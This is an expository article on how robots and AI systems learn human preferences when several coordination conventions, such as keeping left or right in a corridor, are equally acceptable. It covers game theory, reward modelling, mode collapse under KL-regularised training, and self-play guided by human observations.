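# Learning human preferences when several coordination conventions are equally acceptable

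## Coordination problems with several equally good solutions

In a coordination game, each party does best by choosing an action that fits the others' actions. For example, few people care which side of the road they drive on, as long as everyone else uses the same one. A smaller example is a person and a robot approaching each other head-on in a corridor, where each must keep to its own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass equally well, and the outcome is worth 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up face to face, and the outcome is worth 0.

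| | Robot keeps left | Robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists the person's payoff first and the robot's second. The two are always equal because the robot has no interests of its own here; its designers want it to get what the person wants. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) studied real encounters of this kind by having 45 people walk repeatedly past an oncoming robot in a hallway two metres wide.

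A joint strategy specifies an action or plan for each party, and the corridor has four of them. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy in which no party can gain by changing only its own part. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, since a robot that switched to the right would get 0 instead of 1, and both keeping right is another. These two equilibria are pure, meaning that neither party randomises. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each party independently chooses left or right with equal probability. If the person keeps left with probability p, the robot earns p on average by keeping left and 1 − p by keeping right, so the two sides are equally good for it only when p is ½. The same holds with the roles reversed. In the mixed equilibrium, the two parties mismatch half the time and earn ½ on average, compared with 1 in either pure equilibrium.

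Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, studied the same game with two artificial agents whose moves sometimes go wrong, so that an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right one time in ten. Matching choices are then worth 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²) and clashing ones 0.18, but the two pure equilibria remain. The agents can easily work out the best joint strategies, but they cannot work out from the payoffs which of the two to adopt, a difficulty that game theorists call equilibrium selection.

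In purely competitive two-player games such as Go, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does, so a program can train against copies of itself and then face a stranger. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, point out that this guarantee fails when parties have to coordinate. They call two equilibria incompatible if combining one party's strategy from the first with the other party's strategy from the second does not give an equilibrium. For example, two drivers collide if one follows the convention of driving on the left and the other follows the convention of driving on the right. Self-driving cars that train together in simulation may therefore learn never to crash into each other, and still drive on the wrong side of the road in the country where they are deployed.

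### Conventions and focal points

Most philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a regularity in how members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets several conditions. Everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that all conform if at least all but one do. There must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want all to follow if at least all but one followed it. All these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

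The clause about a rival makes a convention arbitrary, so keeping right is a convention only because keeping left would have worked as well. Several philosophers find the definition too demanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) reviews their objections. Tyler Burge's objection is the most relevant to a robot. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argues that they follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists. People who have kept right all their lives may also be unaware of an alternative, and a robot could not count on them to mention one. For the corridor, it is enough to define a convention more loosely, as one of several workable joint strategies, which people follow because each expects the others to.

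Expectations can also come from sources other than past practice. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gave Lewis much of his material, described focal points, which are options that people choose because they stand out and because they expect others to notice this too. Salience means standing out for reasons unrelated to payoff. An arrow painted on the corridor floor does not change the payoffs in the table, but it could settle which side both parties take, though how well people coordinate this way without talking is an empirical question. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the idea with a function that gives each equilibrium a number for how strongly it stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest number. Because the function is defined for each player, an arrow that the person sees but the robot's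 camera misses does not help them coordinate.

### How a robot learns what people value

A robot seldom starts with a payoff table, so its designers have to estimate one. They usually do this through reward learning, in which they fit a reward model, a function that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much people seem to value them. Comparisons are the most common data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to produce scores that predicted the answers, while training the agent to earn high scores.

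The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outcomes, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of ½, and a gap of 1 gives about 0.73. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe this as still the dominant approach and prove that when people's choices follow the formula, the best possible fit recovers the true choice probabilities. The scores themselves can all shift by the same constant without changing any gap.

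People comparing a clip of both parties keeping left with a clip of both keeping right may find them equally good. Christiano and colleagues allowed this answer and recorded it as half a vote for each clip. The training loss for such an answer is −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P), which is smallest at P = ½, where the two clips have equal scores. The model thus learns that the two conventions are worth the same. From comparisons with clips of mismatches, it also learns that both are worth more than a collision, so it learns the payoff table correctly.

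Observed behaviour can be used in place of answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both as choices from a set of options, where the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β r(c)). Here r(c) is the reward of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the set contains two clips and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a demonstration, the set contains every path the person might have taken. The designer has to guess this set because nobody shows it to the person. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

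In the corridor example, suppose a robot watches a building where everyone keeps right. If its designer assumes that people chose "both right" out of all four joint strategies, the robot will conclude that they value passing on the right more than passing on the left. But each person chose only their own side, expecting the other to keep right, so their options were to pass or collide. If the designer models the choice this way, the robot will infer from the same footage that people prefer passing to colliding, but it will remain uncertain whether they care about the side.

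### Why a correct reward does not settle the action

Suppose that the learning has gone perfectly and the robot must now move. It does not control the joint strategy, only its own part, so it has to average over what the person may do. With probability p that the person keeps left, the two options score

- left: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- right: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

With nothing to suggest which side the person will take, p is ½ and both options score ½. The same calculation applies on a larger scale to systems trained for human partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, defines the objective as the expected return over a population of partners. If that population splits evenly between left and right, the objective favours neither side.

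More feedback about outcomes cannot break the tie. Another thousand comparisons would confirm that both conventions are worth 1, and doubling every reward would double both scores. The robot needs to know p, which describes what people do rather than what they value. With n equally good conventions and no clue to the partner's choice, any pick succeeds with probability 1/n, so each added convention makes coordination harder. Even limited knowledge of people's habits can help. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway study, when the robot gave no sign of which side it would take, between 76% and 81% of encounters ended on the side that was customary there. A robot that knew this could do better than a coin toss without learning anything more about anyone's preferences.

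An arbitrary rule for breaking ties would fail half the time if both parties had to choose once and at the same time. It does better in a real corridor because an encounter lasts several seconds and each party can respond to the other. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) presents a navigation method that provably breaks deadlock even when the robot has no bias and no evidence in favour of either side. In its experiments, a robot with a bias towards one side still passed reliably when the person chose the other. The payoff table best describes encounters with little time to recover, such as two vehicles meeting at speed.

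Miscoordination is a multi-agent failure in which the parties share a clear objective but still cannot fit their actions together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a demonstration with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers created the conflict on purpose, these results don't indicate how often deployed systems would miscoordinate. They do show that models trained separately on valid driving rules can coordinate worse than models without that training.

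### Indifference, division and opposed interests

"People like both conventions equally" can describe quite different situations. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Situation | Whose payoff | Both left | Both right | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent person | The person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Divided group | Half the members | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divided group | The other half | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
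| Opposed partners | The person | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed partners | The robot's owner | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Indifference is one person's valuing two options equally, and it is the situation in the original corridor. Asking such a person which side they like better gets the robot nowhere, because there is no preference to report. (If everyone did like the same side better, a correct reward model would rank it first and there would be a good reason to choose it. Lewis gives an example of this too, with three meeting places that both parties rank in the same order.)

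Suppose half the residents of a building want everyone to keep left and half want everyone to keep right, though all of them would rather pass on the wrong side than collide. Their pooled comparisons split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two conventions equal scores, as it would if every resident were indifferent. The model cannot represent the difference between a divided group and an indifferent one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions a single scalar reward and no effects of who is answering. Whether richer data could distinguish the two groups is a separate question. The difference matters in practice because residents of the divided building have a real preference to report when asked, and a single rule for the whole building leaves half of them with the side they like less.

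Two parties to an encounter are opposed partners when each gains more from a different convention. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. It could arise in the corridor if the robot worked for someone else and was carrying a parcel to its owner's door, and that door was on the same wall as the one the person is heading for. Each would gain by keeping to that wall, but they could pass only if one of them took the opposite wall. Both would still prefer any pass to a mismatch, so both pure equilibria remain, but each party has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers.

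The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses the case of a couple choosing between two restaurants. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability ⅔. They then miss each other five times in nine and average ⅔ each, less than the 1 that either would get by giving in. If they instead let a coin toss they can both see decide where they go, they always meet and average 1.5 each. Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light is an everyday example. A shared coin would also solve the original corridor problem, though there it would only have to make the choices match, since neither party would have reason to object to the result.

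### Four views of what the robot should do

One view is that the reward model should keep every acceptable convention, so that training does not discard options that people would have been happy with. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that an AI system should infer from a small sample of behaviour which convention people already use, and conform to it. Other researchers would rather build systems that can work with a new partner without knowing that partner's convention. A fourth view is that the system should propose a convention, by a message or a visible movement. The basic argument for this, given in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is that when the parties want the same thing, whoever announces an action has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to follow.

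## The view that the reward model should keep every acceptable convention

The case for keeping every acceptable convention starts with the information a designer loses by reducing people's judgments to one answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on training models to reflect varied preferences. They grant that merging judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action. But finding one broadly acceptable response differs from recording which responses people would accept and how common each preference is. If a robot's reward model contains only "keep right", it doesn't record that the same people would have been just as happy keeping left. The robot will need that information if its owner moves it to a building where everyone keeps left, or if a cleaning trolley blocks the right side of the corridor.

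Reducing people's conflicting judgments to one answer settles their disagreement, often by a rule nobody chose. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, describes a case with three AI models that keep adjusting to one another's outputs. One model prefers response A to response B by 6 points of reward and has a quarter of the influence. The other two prefer B by 1 point each and share the rest. If the training procedure uses the sizes of the rewards, A wins by 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). If it uses only the probability that each model would pick one response over the other, B wins with the same preferences, because a strong preference counts for no more than a certain win. A designer who keeps the three reward functions separate can at least see the disagreement and decide how to settle it.

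### Several reward functions or one function with several peaks

A designer can keep several conventions by using a multimodal reward model, which contains several reward functions and an estimate of how common each one is. The designer can also use a reward with several peaks, which is a single function that gives its highest score to more than one joint strategy.

The single function is enough to represent the indifferent person in the corridor. Representing the divided building takes two functions, each with a weight of ½. One gives a score of 1 to both people going left and 0.5 to both going right, and the other reverses these scores. A multimodal reward model is therefore suited to cases where people disagree about which convention is better, while indifference can be represented by one reward function with several peaks.

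A single reward function fitted to the divided building's pooled answers would also have two equal peaks, so a designer could mistake divided residents for indifferent ones. The designer could also make the opposite mistake, because two reward functions fitted to a small number of answers from indifferent people may differ by chance, and the robot will then act on a disagreement that doesn't exist.

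People can also differ in how strongly they hold the same preference. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) handles this by multiplying the gap between two scores by a sensitivity drawn from a learned distribution. For an indifferent person the gap is 0, so varying the sensitivity doesn't break the tie. A person may also be unable to compare the two options at all, which *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes from indifference. Equal peaks in the reward model would misdescribe that person's view.

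### Learning several reward functions from rankings

In robotics, the ranking approach to multimodal rewards goes back to *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021). Its running example is a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People disagree about the best shelf, and a robot that fits one reward function to all their answers may suit none of them.

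Myers and colleagues assume that the answers come from M reward functions, which they call experts. An expert may be a person, a group, or one person in a particular mood, such as a usually timid driver who is in a hurry. Each trajectory ξ, a full record of what the robot did, has a list of known features Φ(ξ), and expert m scores it as R_m(ξ) = ω_m · Φ(ξ), where ω_m is an unknown list of weights. A share α_m of the answers comes from expert m, but the robot never learns which expert gave which answer.

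For each query Q, someone ranks K trajectories from best to worst. The Plackett-Luce model treats this as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K, then the best of those left, and so on, and each pick follows the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. If a₁ is the top choice, a₂ the second and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(ranking | Q) = Σ_m α_m Π_i [ exp R_m(ξ_{a_i}) / Σ_{j≥i} exp R_m(ξ_{a_j}) ].

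The product multiplies the successive picks, and the sum averages over the experts who might have made them.

In the divided building, the formula gives the probability that a resident ranks both left first, both right second and a mismatch last. For a resident who prefers the left, the first pick has probability 0.51 and the second 0.62, so the ranking has probability 0.32. For a resident who prefers the right, the picks have probabilities 0.31 and 0.73, so the ranking has probability 0.22. With half the residents in each group, the overall probability is 0.27. Seeing this ranking raises the probability that the resident prefers the left only from 0.50 to 0.58, so the robot needs many rankings to separate the two groups.

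The learning is Bayesian. The robot starts with a prior distribution over the unknown weights and shares, and multiplies it by the probability of each ranking it receives:

P(ω, α | rankings) ∝ P(ω, α) × Π_t P(ranking_t | Q_t, ω, α).

Myers and colleagues use a Gaussian prior for the weights and a uniform prior for the shares. The resulting distribution has no convenient formula, so they sample from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works even when a distribution is known only up to a constant factor.

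They also use these samples to choose the next query. For a candidate set of trajectories, the program simulates the rankings that each sampled setting would produce and estimates the information gain, which is

I = H(ranking | Q) − E[H(ranking | Q, ω, α)].

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The gain is large when the sampled settings give confident but conflicting predictions, because the answer will rule some of them out. It is zero when every setting predicts the same 50/50 odds. Once such a robot was sure that a person was indifferent between left and right, asking which side they like would therefore have no gain. The program picks the best single query at each step, and Myers and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence of queries.

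The main evidence for using more than one reward function comes from simulations with 100 pairs of artificial experts. Each pair answered 15 random queries of six trajectories each, which is long enough that two functions are generally recoverable in theory. The error of the two-function model fell with more answers, while the typical error of the single-function model stayed roughly constant.

They then ran two online studies. In the first, 24 participants ranked flights in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft game. Before each ranking, they were told either to land softly (with probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (0.4). The learning program didn't receive these instructions. In the second, 26 participants in 13 pairs ranked videos of a real Fetch robot putting the banana on a shelf, and one member of the pair was picked at random, with the same probabilities, to answer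 each query. Each participant or pair ranked six trajectories per query, with 15 queries chosen for information gain, 15 chosen at random, and 10 used as a test.

In LunarLander, chosen queries predicted the test rankings after 9 or 10 rounds as well as random queries did after 15, which is about 35% fewer rounds. With the Fetch robot the reduction was only about 10%, because the task was easier and both methods performed similarly by the end. These reductions measure the benefit of choosing queries well, since both methods learned a multimodal reward. The participants had conflicting instructions or favourite shelves, so the studies tested disagreement and don't show how the method would treat people who are indifferent. A designer must also tell the program how many reward functions to look for, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and comparing the results.

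### Later reward models

A fixed number of reward functions is awkward when everyone's preferences differ slightly. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead describes each person by a latent variable, a short list of numbers that the program infers. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), an encoder network takes several of a user's past comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution. The program draws a vector z from that distribution, and a decoder network uses z to score two new options for that user.

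The latent variable z can stop carrying information about the user during training. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by replacing a user's z with random noise, which barely changed VPL's predictions. The encoder had drifted towards giving every user the same distribution. That would be the right result if everyone were indifferent, since users wouldn't differ, but in a divided population it brings back a single averaged reward. An uninformative z is therefore not enough to conclude that people agree.

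Other methods give each response a distribution of scores. Distributional preference learning, also from 2024, predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and a large variance can indicate disagreement. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent two separate camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a diffusion network. The network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form more than one cluster.

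Wang and colleagues compared these clusters with a dataset in which several people had rated the same responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When the human ratings lay within one point of each other, 37.6% of the model's score distributions had separate clusters. The figure was 55.5% when the ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when they included both low and high scores. Separate clusters were therefore more common when people disagreed, but a designer who treated them all as signs of disagreement would count more than a third of the nearly agreed cases as disputed. On standard tests of reward models, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a model with ordinary scores trained on the same data. Ordinary reinforcement learning still needs a single score, and Wang and colleagues generally use the mean of the samples.

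Separate score distributions for each response also leave out who gave which score. In the divided building, half the residents give "both left" a score of 1 and the rest give it 0.5, and the scores for "both right" are split the same way. Neither distribution shows that the residents who give one convention 1 give the other 0.5. The mixture that Myers and colleagues fit keeps this information, because each of its reward functions scores both conventions.

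In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) look for the same kind of structure in anonymous answers from a crowd. Their method represents each trajectory as a vector and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary and keeps both orientations of each direction, since some people like what others dislike. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method weights each orientation by how well it predicts their answers. If a user were indifferent along some direction, both orientations would fit about equally well and cancel out, correctly leaving the reward flat along that direction.

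In a simulated kitchen where some users wanted the robot to open a microwave and others wanted it to move a kettle, Kalra and colleagues' method predicted new users' choices 90.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a single reward model and 50.4% for VPL. But robots trained on the resulting rewards completed the user's preferred task in only 33% of attempts, compared with 27% for the single reward model and 36% for VPL. The success rate was 83% when they gave the method the annotators' identities. Even then, each new user had to answer questions before the robot could adapt.

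### What a policy does with equal peaks

A reward model only scores behaviour. To get a system that acts, designers train a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action or output. They usually start from an existing model, called the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. If π is the new policy, π_ref the reference and r the reward, the training objective is

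J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β now sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to how reliably people choose.

The best policy follows in three steps. First, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Second, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Third, put this into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving

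J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and this penalty reaches its minimum of 0 when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw out what this means for ties. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

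π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is whatever it was in the reference policy, for any β.

Suppose a language model advises two people on how to pass each other in a corridor. Before it is trained on the reward, it mostly suggests keeping right, perhaps because most of the text it learned from came from places where people do, and a fifth of its suggestions would make the two collide. The reward is 1 if both people keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they follow different conventions.

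| Advice | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep right | 72% | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| Both keep left | 8% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Mismatch | 20% | 8.4% | 0.001% |

Training removes the mismatches but keeps the ratio between the two conventions at 9 to 1 throughout. The people who gave the feedback were indifferent between the conventions, so the preference for one of them comes from the reference model.

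*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a single option. The guarantee is weak, since a probability of one in a billion would satisfy it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers a more useful measure, the effective number of distinct correct solutions, which is the exponential of their entropy. Two equally likely conventions count as 2, while a 90 to 10 split counts as about 1.4. In the table, this number is 1.4 before and after training, so the optimum makes the split between the conventions neither more nor less even.

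All this depends on the two conventions receiving exactly equal rewards. If the original habit favors keeping right by 9 to 1, a reward advantage of β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, for keeping left would make the two equally likely, and a larger one would reverse the habit. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, that advantage is 0.0022 on a scale where a successful pass is worth 1. Learned scores are rarely that precise, so small errors in the reward model may determine the convention instead.

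GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the reward of every sufficiently good output so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. This makes sense for a program that proposes new molecules, where variety is useful in itself. It is less suited to the robot in the corridor, whose reward model can usefully keep both conventions while the robot follows just one. If the other person keeps right nine times in ten, a robot that always keeps right will match them 90% of the time, and one that independently copies their split will match them 82% of the time. A robot that chooses evenly will match any partner only half the time. The lower match rate from copying the split is also a reason against distributional pluralism, one of the aims in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, under which a model gives each response as often as people do.

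### Training that narrows the choice further

In practice, reinforcement learning often reduces variety more than the formula for exact ties predicts, partly because raters tend to favour familiar responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters still judged the more typical response to be more helpful. They model the learned reward as the true value plus α log π_ref(y), and estimate α at about 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the reference model.

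Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes about 31 to 1, and a smaller β increases it much further. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate of α comes from average probabilities per token (a word or part of one). People who grew up keeping right might likewise give slightly higher scores to clips of others keeping right, even if they would be equally content with the left. Their habit would then affect the optimum through both the reference policy and the reward.

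The training process can also push in the same direction. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that simply maximises average reward. If p_R and p_L are the probabilities of the two conventions, their equation gives

d/dt log(p_R/p_L) = p_R a_R − p_L a_L,

where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. In the corridor, both conventions have an advantage equal to p_M, the probability of a mismatch, so the right-hand side is p_M (p_R − p_L). Whichever convention is ahead gains further, because the policy tries it more often and so receives more reward for it. The drift slows as mismatches become rare.

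With a KL penalty and an exact tie in reward, the optimal policy keeps the conventions in their original ratio. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of regularisation is therefore too strong for this case, since their equation covers only average reward. Collapse did occur in their experiments, though. In a grid with four equally good regions, a standard training method put most of the policy's probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Dividing each reward by how often the policy reached that outcome spread the probability over all four.

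Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loss in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. The models often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in at least one of several. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the previous one, from eight random base models. Each time, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety fell towards zero. The KL derivation, by contrast, assumes a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the consequence for divided groups as preference collapse, in which stronger optimisation amplifies the majority's view.

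A KL penalty helps only if the reference policy is already varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this on a small language model. In a meal-planning task, the model scored 0.91 for diversity before training and 0.93 after training with a strong penalty, while performing well. In a mathematical task, the model trained with a penalty of the same strength solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% under a method in which it practised correct solutions it had found earlier.

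### What a list of acceptable conventions can do

The main objection to this view is that knowing which conventions are acceptable isn't enough to predict which one the partner will follow. Richer reward models have the same problem. Myers and colleagues' mixture estimates how many people want each shelf, and Kalra and colleagues' method estimates what one user wants, but wanting the left is different from expecting others to keep left. Neither method could distinguish an indifferent person who always keeps right from one who always keeps left.

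The reply is that the list shows where either choice is acceptable, which matters once the robot has evidence about its partner. Suppose the robot gives both keeping right a score of 1, both keeping left a score of v, and a clash a score of 0, and believes that the person will keep left with probability p. Keeping right then has an expected score of 1 − p and keeping left has an expected score of vp, so the robot keeps left only if p is greater than 1/(1 + v). With the correct value, v = 1, it chooses the side the person is more likely to choose. If training has lowered v to 0.5, p must be above ⅔, so the robot will keep right when it meets a person who keeps left 60% of the time, and they will clash 60% of the time. If training has removed keeping left from the list, v is 0, and the robot will keep right even when it is certain that the person will keep left.

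Keeping every convention therefore matters most for a robot that can learn about its partner or switch when asked. The robot can keep conventions that don't show in its everyday behaviour, just as a language model that nearly always gives one answer can still hold information about the others. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to name a US state, the models mostly answered California or Texas. But when asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text.

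For a divided group, the reply works only if the designer has kept the separate reward functions. An averaged model would rate the two sides equally, even though each side is worse for half the residents. With the two separate functions, the designer can see which residents would be worse off and by how much. In the indifferent person's corridor, neither side is worse, so the robot can keep to whichever side the other person is likely to take, if it can find out which side that is.

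## The view that AI should infer the convention people already use

People who share a corridor every day have usually settled on a side, and a robot that joins them can learn which one by watching. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat the robot as a newcomer and want it to follow the group's existing convention, so that people don't have to adapt to it. If the people in the corridor keep right, each of them expects the next person to do so too, but the reward does not include that expectation.

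Language is a larger example. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that an agent trained from scratch in self-play, with copies of itself, would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even in a cooperative game with free communication. Any code the copies shared would earn the same reward. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Some players learn to read a hint as pointing to a card other than the one it describes. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, found that none of the agents they tested had learned to do this.

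Inferring the convention is feasible because few patterns of behaviour are stable. To copy people without assuming stability, a robot would have to see what they do in almost every situation. If it can assume that the group is playing some equilibrium, it can work out the equilibria and needs only enough evidence to tell them apart. The corridor has two pure equilibria, so seeing one person keep right would be enough if people never made mistakes.

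### Adding a little imitation to self-play

The most direct method is to list every equilibrium and choose the one that makes the observed moves most likely. The list is far too long for most tasks, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use the observations to guide training instead. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent i learns a policy π_i that maximises

J_i = expected reward + λ Σ log π_i(a | s),

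where the sum covers the observed situations s and the moves a that someone in agent i's role made in them. The second term rewards the agent for giving those moves a high probability, and λ sets how much this counts.

The corridor example shows how data determine which convention training reaches. Suppose two copies of the robot train together and each keeps right with probability q. If one copy becomes slightly more likely to keep right, its expected reward changes at a rate of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Self-play alone therefore ends with both copies on the right if q starts above ½, and on the left if it starts below. A single observation of someone keeping right adds λ/q to this rate. With λ = 0.1, training ends on the right from any starting point above about 0.36, and with λ above 0.125, it ends there from any starting point.

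If λ is 0.1 and q starts below 0.36, the copies settle at a q of about 0.14, where they follow neither convention properly. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a constant λ can create false equilibria like this one, and suggest shrinking λ to zero during training. In their experiments, a constant λ of 1 caused no visible problems.

They tested the method in three simulated environments. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the convention of the group it would join. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations drove badly.

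In the second environment, a speaker used any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages, and pairs that had trained separately could not communicate. Imitation alone was enough to train a new speaker, which only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. Imitation failed badly for a new listener, which also had to move to the right place, but a listener trained with the combined objective did well after relatively few observations.

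The third environment was a Stag Hunt, in which two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or meet at a stag worth 5 points to each. Agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt the stag, because an agent that hunts alone earns nothing. Agents trained with the combined objective often did learn to hunt it when given a moderate number of observations of a hunter. This problem differs from the corridor because the two conventions are not equally good, but the result shows that observations can lead an agent to a convention it would hardly ever find by itself.

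The partners in all three tests were artificial agents. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar idea to recordings of human drivers. They trained an imitation policy on a small sample of driving, then trained a second policy in self-play on about 60 years of simulated driving, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. They tested each policy among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys.

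| Training method | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data eliminated two thirds of the collisions that self-play caused, although the cars left the road somewhat more often. The replayed vehicles could not react, so the test measures how well a car fits in with what people did but gives little evidence of how they would have responded to it. The 30 minutes also understate the human information involved, because every simulation started from recorded positions and destinations, so the cars began on the side of the road where people had been driving.

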